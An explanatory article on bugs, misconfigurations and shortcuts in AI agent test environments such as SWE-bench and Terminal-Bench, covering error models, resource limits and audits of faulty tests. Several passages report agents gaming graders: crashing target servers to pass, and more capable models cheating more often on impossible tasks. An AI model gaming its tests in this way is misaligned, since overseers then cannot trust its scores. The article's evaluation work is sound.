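# Bugs, misconfigurations and unintended shortcuts in the environments used to test AI agents

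## The parts of an agent test and how a defect changes its score

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools. It reads a task, then runs commands or edits files, reading the result of each action, until it stops or runs out of time. Developers, governments and independent testers measure what agents can do by giving them tasks in a computer environment, where a program called the grader checks whether each run succeeded. The environment consists of all the files, programs, services and networks the agent can see or act on during the test. Testers compare agents on fixed sets of these tasks, called benchmarks.

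The environment and the grader are software, and they have bugs. Some bugs cause spurious failures, where an agent fails a task it would otherwise have completed. Others cause false passes, where an agent passes without completing the task through the ability the test is meant to measure. How much either kind changes a benchmark score depends on how good the agent is.

### One task from start to grade

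The task django__django-11099 began as a bug report about Django, a Python framework for building websites. Two of Django's validators check that a username contains only letters, digits and a few symbols. In *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, Grosse reported that both also accept a name ending in a line break, because the dollar sign at the end of their search pattern allows one there. Grosse proposed new markers for both ends of the pattern, but a reviewer found that the opening marker already worked, and Django's developers changed only the closing one.

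The benchmark SWE-bench turns this piece of history into a test by using the bug report as the task text and putting the code in a container, an isolated package of software and files with set limits on memory, processor and network. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explains that each task needs its own container because the code must be exactly as it was before the developers merged their fix. SWE-bench's *Docker Setup Guide* describes building each container in three layers: software common to all tasks, one of about 60 Python set-ups, and whatever the individual task requires.

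Two more pieces of software surround the model. The harness starts the environment, runs the agent and calls the grader. The scaffold turns the model into an agent by supplying prompts, tools and a loop. Terms vary, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls the first an "evaluation harness" and the second an "agent harness". Both have settings that someone has to choose. In the UK AI Security Institute's version of *SWE-bench Verified*, the default prompt is a one-line request to solve the issue, followed by the issue text, and internet access is off unless the tester turns it on.

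*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) divides the loop into three repeated steps. The agent produces an action based on its memory. The software executes that action, which changes the environment and returns an observation. The agent then adds its response and the observation to its memory. On the Django task, an agent might search for the validators, open the file, edit two patterns, try a username with a line break, and stop. The harness keeps a transcript, the full record of messages, tool calls and results.

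The harness then applies the agent's edits to the code and grades them by running tests that the agent has not seen. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two sets of tests. Tests in the first set fail on the original code and pass once the bug is fixed. Tests in the second set pass both before and after the fix, and catch edits that break something else. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) took both sets from the real projects, where the developers had written tests to go with their fix. The median task has 51 tests of the second kind. A task counts as resolved only if every test passes, and the benchmark score is the percentage of tasks resolved. The developers' own patch serves as the reference solution, which the grader should accept.

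The grader checks the state the agent leaves behind and ignores what the agent claims. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent announces a successful booking, and the grader checks whether the reservation exists in the database. For the Django task, the state is the behaviour of the edited code. Grosse's pattern differs from the one Django adopted, but both reject the line break, so a test of behaviour should accept either.

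### Three benchmarks

Much of the evidence about defects comes from three benchmarks. SWE-bench contains 2,294 issues from 12 Python projects. When it was released, the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of them. In 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that software engineers had checked, and developers came to report scores on it routinely when announcing new models.

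Terminal-Bench tests agents on command-line jobs such as compiling code or configuring a system. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks, each with an instruction, a container, a test suite and a reference solution (*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, 2026). Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues found defects in 28 of these tasks and released the repaired set as version 2.1 (*Benchmarks as Software*, 2026).

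Cybench has 40 tasks from four capture-the-flag competitions. In each task, the solver exploits a weakness in a program or server to obtain a secret string, called the flag, and the grader compares the solver's answer with the correct flag. At release, agents working without hints solved only tasks that the fastest human team had solved within 11 minutes. The hardest task had taken the fastest human team almost 25 hours.

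### Why an agent test has more places to break

GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, has fewer parts than an agent test. Epoch AI lists a prompt template, a question and four possible answers. Changing the prompt and sampling settings moved one model's average between 74% and 80%, a spread too small to distinguish from chance on so few questions. On SWE-bench Verified, changing only the scaffold made a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. A scaffold that gets a lower score from a model is not a defect, but the comparison gives an idea of how much an agent's score depends on the software around the model.

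*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difficulty to two features. The task set-up includes an environment and tools, which someone must build and maintain, and the result has no fixed form. A multiple-choice grader compares one letter with another, whereas the Django grader has to check an arbitrary edit to a large body of code.

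Agent tasks can also break with age because, unlike multiple-choice questions, they often rely on software packages, websites or online services that change after the test is released. Buchanan and colleagues found tasks in Terminal-Bench that had stopped working for this reason alone.

A model answering a multiple-choice question has no access to the answer key, but NIST, the US standards institute, points out that an agent that can run code has many more unintended ways to pass. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a technical report on a model tested on Terminal-Bench, says that the benchmark's grader runs its test scripts in the same container the agent worked in. Any changes the agent made there are therefore still in place when grading starts.

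Epoch AI rates the environment's typical effect on scores as small, and the scaffold's as far larger, except where the environment is broken or agents can exploit a large share of the tasks. A tester who has not looked for defects cannot know whether this exception applies.

### Task validity and outcome validity

Zhu and colleagues state two conditions for a sound test. Task validity holds when an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability the test is meant to measure. Outcome validity holds when a positive grade means that the agent did the task. The link between ability and success and the link between success and grade must each hold in both directions.

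Hypothetical variants of the Django task show how task validity and outcome validity can each fail. If the container had too little memory to run Django, a capable agent would fail. If it held the project's later history, an agent with no idea how patterns work could copy the fix. Both defects break task validity, the first by causing a spurious failure and the second by allowing a false pass. Outcome validity breaks when the grader is at fault. A grader that compared the text of the edit with the reference solution would reject Grosse's own proposal, which works. A grader that tested only the first of the two validators would accept an edit that left the second one broken.

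The real ticket nearly had that last problem. During review, someone noticed that the tests submitted with the fix did not cover a line break at the start of a username. The reviewer then confirmed that Django already rejected such names, so the gap was harmless. But SWE-bench takes its tests from the projects themselves, so it inherits any gaps the developers left.

For someone repairing a test, it matters which link broke. For the score, only the direction of the error counts.

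### The error model

Let p be the true solve rate, the share of runs in which the agent would do the task by the intended ability if the environment had no defects. Suppose that defects turn a share f of these would-be successes into failures, and a share g of the would-be failures into passes. Out of all runs, p(1 − f) then pass deservedly and (1 − p)g pass undeservedly. The score s is the sum:

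s = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)g

Subtracting p gives the bias, the distance between the score and the truth:

s − p = (1 − p)g − pf

The two cases below are illustrations, with rates picked to show the arithmetic.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| True solve rate, p | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Would-be successes lost, f | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Would-be failures passed, g | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Deserved passes, p(1 − f) | 0.470 | 0.019 |
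| False passes, (1 − p)g | 0.020 | 0.029 |
| Score, s | 0.49 | 0.048 |

In case A the grader misgrades five of every hundred runs, three in one direction and two in the other, so the score is off by only one point. A roughly correct score is therefore weak evidence that the environment works. In case B the score is more than double the true score, and about 60% of the passes are false, even though g is lower than in case A. This happens because case B has far more failures that the defect can turn into passes.

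The formula can be rewritten as s = g + (1 − f − g)p, so an agent with no ability scores g and a perfect agent scores 1 − f. The two errors cancel at p = g/(f + g), which is 0.40 with the rates of case A. The score is too high when p is below that value and too low when p is above it. Running more trials does not correct this error, because averaging only reduces the random scatter around s.

So false passes matter most where real success is rare. Many tests of dangerous capabilities sit in that region, at least when they are new, because their designers want to notice the first signs of an ability that models mostly lack. Cybench at its release was one such test. Ordinary benchmarks often start there too: with SWE-bench at 1.96%, a g of 2% would have been enough to produce the whole score from a model that could fix nothing. (That is a point about scores of this size, and no evidence about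 Claude 2.)

Near the top of the scale, the main concern is spurious failures. With case A's defect rates, an agent whose true solve rate is 0.95 scores 0.895, and more than half of its recorded failures are spurious. OpenAI had to consider whether failures were spurious when the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months. It audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not reliably solve, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of more than half. Once models acquire a dangerous ability, spurious failures on a test for that ability can make them look safer than they are.

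Some evidence on the size of g in practice comes from Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), who searched the centre's old transcripts for runs that had passed by cheating. They count as cheating any exploitation of a gap between what a task should measure and how its builders implemented it. They found such passes in 0.3% of runs on Cybench and 4.8% of runs on the centre's internal version of CVE-Bench, where agents attack software with known weaknesses. In the CVE-Bench cases, agents had crashed the target server instead of exploiting the weakness in question. Both figures are lower bounds, and they are shares of all runs, while g is a share of would-be failures only. If half the runs on a test were would-be successes, and every cheating run would otherwise have failed, 4.8% of all runs would mean a g of nearly 10%.

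The repair of Terminal-Bench allows a rough check on the formula. Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on the old and new versions. Scores mostly rose, some by more than ten percentage points, but the two weakest agents, both below 40% on the old version, lost accuracy. The researchers note that most of the repaired tasks were hard, so making them solvable did little for agents that rarely solve hard tasks. That explains why weak agents gained little, but not why two of them lost accuracy. Some repairs also made graders stricter, which removed credit for false passes, and these make up a larger share of a weak agent's passes. The drop therefore fits the formula's prediction, though two agents are limited evidence and chance could account for part of it.

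The formula is a simplification because it treats f and g as fixed properties of a benchmark, when they also depend on the agent. A slow agent may hit a time limit that doesn't affect a fast one. And g may well grow with ability, since an agent that is good at solving problems is also good at finding shortcuts, the unintended routes to a passing score. NIST cites an experiment in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic made benchmark tasks impossible, so that an agent could pass only by cheating. The more capable models generally cheated more often. If that holds widely, the same defect distorts two agents' scores by different amounts, and so also distorts the comparison between them.

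### Training-data contamination is a separate problem

A model can also pass because its training data included the answer. SWE-bench's issues and fixes are public, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI tested several models for this kind of memorization, including on the same Django task. Given only the identifier django__django-11099, with no container or code, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the substance of the bug report and the complete fix. OpenAI used prompts designed to elicit memorized material, so the result shows that the model had memorized the answer, but not how much of it the model would reproduce in a normal run.

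A memorised fix differs from a defect in the environment because the answer is in the model's parameters. Repairing the container or the grader cannot remove it, so the tester needs tasks that the model has not seen. If the answer is instead in the container or within reach over the network, the tester can delete it or block access to it. The command that fetches such an answer also tends to appear in the transcript, while recall from memory may leave no trace. In the error model, g includes only the passes that a defect in the environment made possible.

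The term "contamination" can be confusing, because Hamin and Edelman use "solution contamination" for answers that an agent finds during the run, which is an environment defect. Contamination from training data and environment defects can also mask each other. One SWE-bench task has tests that require a parameter called edit_only, which the task text does not explicitly ask for, so an agent could do everything in the description and still fail. GPT-5.2 passed, and its reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later Django release. Contamination had prevented a spurious failure, so neither problem was visible in its score.

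## Runs that fail because of containers, dependencies or services

An agent run needs a working container, any software the container has to download, and usually a remote service that runs the model. A fault in any of these can end the run before the agent finishes the task. Buchanan and colleagues had to remove about 27% of all trials before analysing failed runs on Terminal-Bench, because harness failures, provider interruptions, container crashes and similar errors had left no result to interpret. Other testers report far lower rates. Some crashed runs would have failed anyway, so crashes lower a score by at most the share of runs that crash.

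### Dependencies that change after release

Each container starts from an image, a saved copy of the files it needs. The image stays the same, but the agent may install a package during the run, or the grader may download a testing tool. If either has changed or disappeared since the environment was released, a solution that used to work fails, a problem maintainers call drift.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 came with prebuilt container images so that everyone would run the same software. But six months later, Terminal-Bench (2026) listed nine tasks whose external dependencies had changed, and Buchanan and colleagues later counted 12. In version 1.0, a solution to the download-youtube task could work one day and fail the next because YouTube kept changing its protections against bots (Terminal-Bench, 2025).

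Drift usually appears in the logs as a package manager or compiler error, such as a missing package, conflicting versions, or a function that no longer exists. *Taming the Drift* (2026) classified 1,040 causes of failure in Dockerfiles, the files of instructions for building images. About 65% were in the application's own dependencies and build steps, and only 2% were in the base image, the operating-system layer underneath. The study covered general software projects, so the proportions may differ for benchmarks.

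The simplest check for drift is to run the reference solution again. Buchanan and colleagues also asked several language models to label defective tasks, but the models agreed poorly on which tasks had drifted. Rerunning the reference solution caught all 12 drifted tasks. This result is partly circular, because the researchers had relied on broken reference solutions to detect drift. The check would miss a change in a package that only some agents install.

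Drift mostly lowers scores, but it can also raise them. In the Terminal-Bench task overfull-hbox, a broken build left the grader without its comparison data, and it accepted outputs that the repaired grader rejects. The pass rate fell from 53% to 37% after the repair.

A package can also be unavailable because a server refuses the request or the tester's network blocks it. The log then shows a failed connection, a failed name lookup, or HTTP status 429, the standard code for too many requests. The AI developer Poolside had this problem with graders that downloaded packages from public registries during grading. The registries limited the number of requests, so a correct solution could fail because the grader could not install its own software. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), Poolside patched some images and graders, and averaged four runs of each benchmark to reduce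 the remaining noise.

The lasting fix is to put everything the grader needs into the container image. OpenAI (2025) changed its SWE-Lancer benchmark so that it no longer needs an internet connection, which OpenAI described as a primary source of variability in model performance. New Terminal-Bench tasks must pass an automatic check that the grader cannot download anything during a trial, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), written by a contributor to the benchmark.

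### Memory, time limits and busy machines

When a container exceeds its memory limit, Linux kills a process inside it, and the log usually shows exit code 137 (128 plus 9, the number of the kill signal). The code is the same whether the agent wrote a wasteful program or the limit was too low for any reasonable solution. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), where agents try to make programs run faster, grades runs as usual when the agent caused such a kill, but excludes runs that an outside service or the infrastructure interrupted. That makes sense for a test of efficiency, though a kill on a test of general coding ability needs further investigation.

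Build tools often start one job per processor core, so a container that exposes all the cores of a large server but has a small memory allowance can run out of memory. The AI developer Z.ai found this problem in a Terminal-Bench 2.0 task and limited the number of visible cores. It also installed a standard package of process tools because the Claude Code scaffold had crashed without it. Z.ai reports that environment fixes of this kind, applied across all 89 tasks, raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. Some of the fixes helped only that scaffold, so other agents might not gain as much.

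Time limits end far more runs than memory limits do. More than half of the failed runs that Buchanan and colleagues analysed on Terminal-Bench 2.1 had timed out. The share ranged from 18% with Google's Gemini CLI scaffold to 68% with Claude Code. The harness usually records a timeout as a separate type of error, and it may also record the signal that stopped the agent. In *KISS* (2026), a test of agents on Earth-science simulations, exit code −15 marks runs that were still active at the 60-minute limit. The harness can still grade a run that times out, and 11.8% of such runs on Terminal-Bench passed.

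Buchanan and colleagues raised the time limits up to 32-fold to see how many agents had only needed more time. Few timeouts remained, except among the smallest models. With the standard limits, GPT-5.4 had scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex scaffold than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's default scaffold. Most of that gap closed with more time, and for GPT-5.4 mini a gap of 30 points shrank to 5. Codex's advantage under the standard limits therefore came mainly from its speed. These timeouts are spurious failures only if the test should not measure speed.

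Timeouts are much rarer under long time limits. *SWE-Serve* (2026), which tests engineering work on software that serves AI models, gave agents 210 minutes per attempt, and 0.9% of attempts failed at the time limit.

An overloaded machine is harder to recognise because it may produce no error. Every command takes a little longer, and some agents run out of time. Hardware affects command times even when a single agent has the machine to itself. The *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (2026) found that, in this case, command times on Terminal-Bench depended most on the processor's clock speed. It is still unclear which component causes the slowdown when several agents share a machine.

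Overload shows up in measurements of the host, so testers have to record these during the run. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) increased the load on one server from 0.5 to 6 requests per second while logging delays, memory use and processor use. Where memory and processor use did not explain the delays, the researchers measured how fast the machine wrote to disk and how long its processors waited for the disk. Terminal-Bench's reviewers looked for similar faults by running reference solutions and graders in parallel and back to back. According to Snorkel AI, this exposes failures that a single clean run never will.

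### Anthropic's test of resource limits

Anthropic's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard, and as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes the cause and the experiment that followed.

The software that runs containers has two settings for a resource such as memory: the guaranteed allocation, which it reserves for the container in advance, and the kill limit, at which it stops the container. Terminal-Bench recommends one figure per task, and Anthropic had used that figure for both settings. The software therefore stopped a container as soon as it exceeded its allocation, even briefly. The official leaderboard used a different hosting service, which let containers exceed their allocation temporarily.

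Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended figures to no limit at all. It kept the Claude model, the scaffold and the tasks the same. It gives detailed figures for three of the settings:

| Resource setting | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with strict limits |
|---|---|---|
| Strict (1x the specification) | 5.8% | – |
| Up to 3x the specification | 2.1% | No detectable change (p = 0.40) |
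| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Infrastructure errors fell by 3.7 points between strict limits and 3x, a drop too large to attribute to chance, but the score barely changed. Anthropic's explanation is that most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway, because the agent was pursuing an approach that was not leading to a solution when it hit the memory limit. In terms of the error model, f was much smaller than the crash rate.

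Anthropic says it saw this pattern in the runs themselves. The scores alone cannot establish it. A p-value of 0.40 means that if there were no real effect, chance would still produce a difference at least this large 40% of the time, so the scores are compatible with either no effect or a small one. If half of the rescued runs had gone on to pass, the score would have risen by about 1.9 points, which is close to the spread of just under 2 points that Anthropic reports across its moderate settings.

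Above 3x, errors fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4. Even if every run that stopped crashing had passed, more than 2 points of that gain must have come from runs that had not been crashing. With more memory, agents could install large packages, start resource-intensive processes and run test suites that would not otherwise fit.

Memory limits can favour some agents over others, as in the task bn-fit-modify, which requires fitting a statistical model called a Bayesian network. Some models begin by installing Python's standard data-science packages. Under tight limits, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models stay within the limit by writing the mathematics themselves using only Python's built-in library. The limit therefore affects whether the task rewards economical agents or those that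 make good use of resource-intensive tools. Anthropic considers both worth testing, but a score is hard to interpret without knowing which limits applied.

The boundary at 3x is less clear than this account suggests. One of the two tasks that Anthropic highlights as gaining from extra memory, compile-compcert, is also among the tasks with environment defects that Buchanan and colleagues repaired for version 2.1. Some of the gain above 3x may have come from tasks whose original limits were too low for a valid solution.

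The effect went in the same direction for Anthropic's other models, though its size varied. Anthropic has not rigorously tested other developers' models. It also ran 227 SWE-bench problems ten times each, increasing memory up to fivefold. Scores rose with each increase, but only by 1.54 points in total. Anthropic expected the effect to be smaller on SWE-bench because its tasks need fewer resources.

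Anthropic recommends specifying a guaranteed allocation and a separate kill limit for each task. The limit should be far enough above the allocation to absorb brief spikes, but close enough that scores at the two settings differ by no more than chance would explain. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a kill limit of three times the guaranteed allocation met that condition. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard differences below 3 points until testers document and match their settings.

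### How Terminal-Bench 4.0 set its limits

Terminal-Bench 3.0 came out in July 2026 with 74 new tasks. Its maintainers then found that some tasks were failing because they allowed too little time, memory or processing power for the work. Snorkel AI describes this as a benchmark-wide calibration problem, which reviewers could see only by comparing agents' behaviour across all the tasks.

Version 4.0 followed in August. Terminal-Bench's maintainers ran the tasks with far more resources than they expected agents to need, then chose settings that did not affect the final results. They credit Anthropic's method, and the engineer who wrote Anthropic's study ran the calibration. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which the leading models rarely or never reach.

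Anthropic's 3x recommendation was meant to keep some pressure on resources, whereas version 4.0 sets a limit that agents hardly ever reach, which puts almost no pressure on speed. Version 4.0 is therefore a weaker test of how quickly an agent works, and its scores depend less on how fast the tester's machines are.

The maintainers report fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0. Most remaining errors are model refusals or responses that exceed the model's output limit. Claude Sonnet 5 hit both the time limit and the output limit in some runs. It used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, against 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. The maintainers had not turned on a setting that allows longer responses, which they say might have helped, so some of Sonnet 5's failures may still come from the configuration.

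The release also fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, so comparing scores on versions 3.0 and 4.0 would not isolate the effect of the new limits. Under the benchmark's new numbering rules, any change to an agent's resources requires a new major version and a complete rerun. If only the grader has changed, testers can regrade the old runs.

### Tasks that evaluators cannot run

Some evaluators leave out tasks that do not work on their machines. OpenAI ran its o3 and o4-mini models on 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because the other 23 did not run on its internal infrastructure. Epoch AI uses 484 and leaves out 16. According to its page on *SWE-bench Verified*, it typically excludes tasks because their tests need network access, which Epoch blocks to prevent cheating, or because their code is incompatible with the package versions specified for the task.

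Most of these problems seem specific to an evaluator's set-up. Anthropic ran 489 of the 500 tasks for Claude Sonnet 3.7, then fixed the rest and ran all 500 for later models. Epoch excludes 16 tasks, but agents solved at least 11 of them in runs by SWE-bench's developers.

Leaving tasks out probably has little effect on scores. Epoch calculates that excluding its 16 tasks would change GPT-5 mini's result on the SWE-bench developers' leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. In the worst case, where a model solves everything except the excluded tasks, the difference would be 3.2 points for Epoch's selection and 4.6 for OpenAI's. Readers can check the effect if they know which tasks were excluded and results for individual tasks are public.

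### Faults in the service that runs the model

Testers usually access a model through a provider, a company that runs it on its servers and answers requests over the internet. Several providers may offer the same open model, and they do not all run it equally well. Epoch AI tested five open models through different providers on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, and averaged the scores over four runs. It also tested one of the models, GLM-4.6, on tau-bench, where an agent serves a simulated customer. Scores differed between providers for every model, by varying amounts.

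Several providers returned rate-limit errors, especially for GLM-4.6, and a few requests exceeded the ten-minute limit. Epoch retried each failed question up to three times and marked it wrong if it still failed, which lowered the scores of unreliable providers. Epoch normally makes sure that no errors remain before it publishes a score on its benchmarking hub.

Other faults produced responses that the harness treated as normal. Some providers returned empty or cut-off answers even though the model had not reached its output limit. Others applied a lower limit than they advertised. One provider did not receive the setting for how much a model reasons, so GPT-OSS 120B performed the same at low, medium and high. In an agent test, a cut-off response may contain half a command or none, which can make the model look incompetent in the transcript.

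The format in which testers send requests also affects scores. According to Epoch, the developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on tau-bench between its own interface and the widely used OpenAI-compatible one. This gap is larger than any effect in Anthropic's memory experiment, but the figure comes from MiniMax itself.

New models are the most exposed to provider bugs, because providers often need time to fix them after a release, which is when independent testers want to publish results. A tester can compare a provider's results with those from the developer's own service. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* introduces a tool for this, with reference scores from the official service for Kimi K2.6. EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)* describes a related check of whether providers enforce the model's required settings. The check leaves rate limits, server errors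 and timeouts out of its main measures and reports them as a separate error rate.

Slow responses from the model provider can also use up an agent's time. Anthropic has noticed that pass rates change with the time of day and suspects heavy traffic is the cause, but it has not measured the effect. It suggests spreading runs over different times of day and several days.

### Ordinary variation between runs

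Scores also change when nothing is broken. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They tested all 12 combinations of three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings (temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words), running each combination ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 runs.

For a single combination, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points. Scores still varied with the temperature set to zero, which should in theory make a model give the same answer every time, because small rounding differences in the computation can still change a word.

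A single different word in a model's output can change the result of a run. In two runs of the same Django task at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B produced 93 identical tokens before the wording diverged. One run then searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

Bjarnason and colleagues mention that timing and the behaviour of tools may contribute to these figures, along with the model's own randomness, and their experiment does not separate these effects. A similar difficulty arises in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), where one model's score on a business software task ranged from 0 to 0.679. The paper rules out the environment as the cause because each run started from an identical state, but resetting the data does not rule out a slow server or a provider error.

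Comparing two agents at the usual 5% significance level, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, takes roughly 15.7σ²/δ² runs per agent, where σ is the standard deviation and δ is the difference to detect. At the study's median σ of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes nine runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36.

The same formula can be applied to Anthropic's SWE-bench result. Scores on 227 problems vary more from run to run than scores on 500. If Claude's results vary about as much as those in the study, σ would be about 2.2 points, and ten runs at each setting would reliably detect only differences of 2.8 points or more. The gain of 1.54 points could therefore be partly chance, although scores rose with each increase in memory, which is some additional evidence that the effect is real.

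### Finding the cause of a failed run

The tester first sorts failed runs by how they ended. Rate limits, server errors and failed connections suggest a problem with a service. Package and compiler errors during set-up suggest that a dependency has changed. Exit code 137 and timeouts are ambiguous, because either the agent or the environment's memory and time limits can cause them. The tester should also check runs that ended normally for empty or cut-off responses. Whether to exclude crashed runs from the score is a separate decision, and it should not depend on which agent benefits.

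The reference solution should be rerun first because it involves no model, so if its result changes between runs, the environment or the grader is responsible. *BeyondSWE* (2026) ran each task's tests five times and discarded tasks with inconsistent results. Five runs will catch frequent faults but often miss rare ones. A fault that occurs in one run out of ten has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of not appearing in any of the five. Running several copies at once can expose faults that depend on load.

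Rerunning the agent can help the tester tell a temporary fault from a broken task, because a rate limit or brief overload tends to hit different tasks each time, while a broken task keeps failing. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) reports five Terminal-Bench tasks on which the tests timed out for two different agents at every effort setting. When different agents fail on the same tasks with the same error, the environment or grader is the more likely cause.

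When a run is killed or times out, the next step is to repeat it with more memory or time. If the reference solution passes only with the higher limit, the original limit was a defect. Buchanan and colleagues set limits to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and grader had used. If errors fall but the score stays level, the crashes had little effect on the score. If the score keeps rising after the errors have nearly gone, the extra resources are probably making the task easier. On the five tasks with test timeouts, raising the limit to an hour for one agent's solutions made no difference, so the timeouts were not caused by a slightly low limit.

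Finally, the tester changes one part of the set-up at a time, such as the host or the provider, and compares the scores with each other and with published results. Anthropic found its memory problem because its scores did not match the leaderboard. The tester needs enough runs to tell a real difference from ordinary variation. With one run per set-up and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the tester can reliably detect only differences of about 6 points or more. That is as large as the whole effect of removing the resource limits in Anthropic's experiment.

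## Tasks that cannot be solved and graders that reject correct work

Even when the machine works properly, an agent can fail because the task has no acceptable answer or because the grader accepts only one of several correct answers. These faults are harder to notice than a crash because the run ends normally, and nothing in the log distinguishes the recorded failure from one caused by the agent's lack of ability.

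### Running the reference solution

The basic check is to run the reference solution in the environment exactly as agents will receive it and see whether the grader accepts the result. Buchanan and colleagues automated this for Terminal-Bench with a check that rebuilds a task's environment before running the solution. Maintainers can start it by hand or have it run on every proposed change to the task.

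An intermittent fault that strikes a share q of runs shows up at least once in n runs with a probability of:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a grader wrongly fails 5% of runs, ten runs have only a 40% chance of revealing the fault. Raising that chance to 95% takes 59 runs. If ten runs show no wrongful failures, the true rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

Whether 59 runs are worthwhile depends on how many tasks share the fault. In a benchmark of 89 tasks, a fault that makes one task fail 5% of the time lowers a perfect agent's score by less than 0.1 points. If the same faulty code grades all 89 tasks, the score drops by 5 points, but a single pass through the benchmark would then reveal the fault with 99% probability. Long series of runs are useful mainly for benchmarks with few tasks, where each task has a large effect on the score.

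A reference solution can fail without lowering agents' scores. Buchanan and colleagues repaired 28 Terminal-Bench tasks. In five of them, they changed only the reference solution, and the agents' average pass rate did not rise on any of the five. Agents never see the reference solution, so a fault confined to it does not affect their results, but it does leave maintainers without proof that the task can be solved.

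The check also misses a large class of faults. Developers usually write the grader while looking at the reference solution, so the reference passes even when the tests require choices that the task text never mentions. An agent that makes different choices fails. Rerunning the reference will not reveal this problem, or a mistake that the reference and the grader share, such as a wrong answer in the answer key. To find these faults, someone has to compare the task text with the tests or try a second correct solution.

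### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

To select the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems. Epoch AI later described the benchmark's error rate as relatively low, but an audit OpenAI published in February 2026 found many faults that the first review had missed.

OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times on the benchmark and selected the 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in about 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

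| Fault | Share of the 138 | Problems (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check functions the task text does not mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

The task pylint-dev__pylint-4551 has the first fault. The agent must make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called get_annotation. The project's developers chose that name for their own fix, and it does not appear in the task text. An agent that solves the problem without a function of that name gets an import error, which stops the tests in that file from running.

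The second fault occurs in sympy__sympy-18199, a task based on a fix for three separate reports about one mathematical function. The task text includes only the third report, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the problem described and then failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% is a share of the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which it had selected because o3 kept failing them. The 82 faulty problems make up 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems. The audit did not cover the other 362. Since o3 solved those consistently, they probably contain few tests that reject correct work, unless o3 remembered the fixes. They could still contain tests that accept incomplete work, because selecting problems by their failures does not reveal such tests.

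If all 82 tasks were impossible, no agent could score above 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so most of that agent's failures would be due to faulty tasks. But 83.6% is not a strict limit, because an agent that remembers the expected answer can pass a faulty test, as GPT-5.2 did with the edit_only parameter. In all, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

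OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* describes the newer benchmark as more difficult and more resistant to contamination. The benchmark has 1,865 tasks, 731 of them public, from 41 code repositories. Its tasks and tests still come from the history of real projects.

Five months later, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) estimated that about 30% of these tasks were broken.

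The audit began with an automatic filter that examined each task's instructions, tests and previous model attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Two separate reviews of the flagged tasks followed. In one, AI agents ran tests and inspected the project's code, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. In the other, five experienced engineers reviewed each task and formed their own view before seeing the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

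These percentages refer to the whole public set, unlike the 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified. The true share could be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, or lower, because reviewers who see only flagged tasks may be inclined to find fault with them.

OpenAI sorted the faults into four categories:

- tests that demand details the task text does not specify
- task texts that leave out requirements the tests enforce
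- tests that check too little, so that incomplete work passes
- task texts that point towards the wrong behaviour

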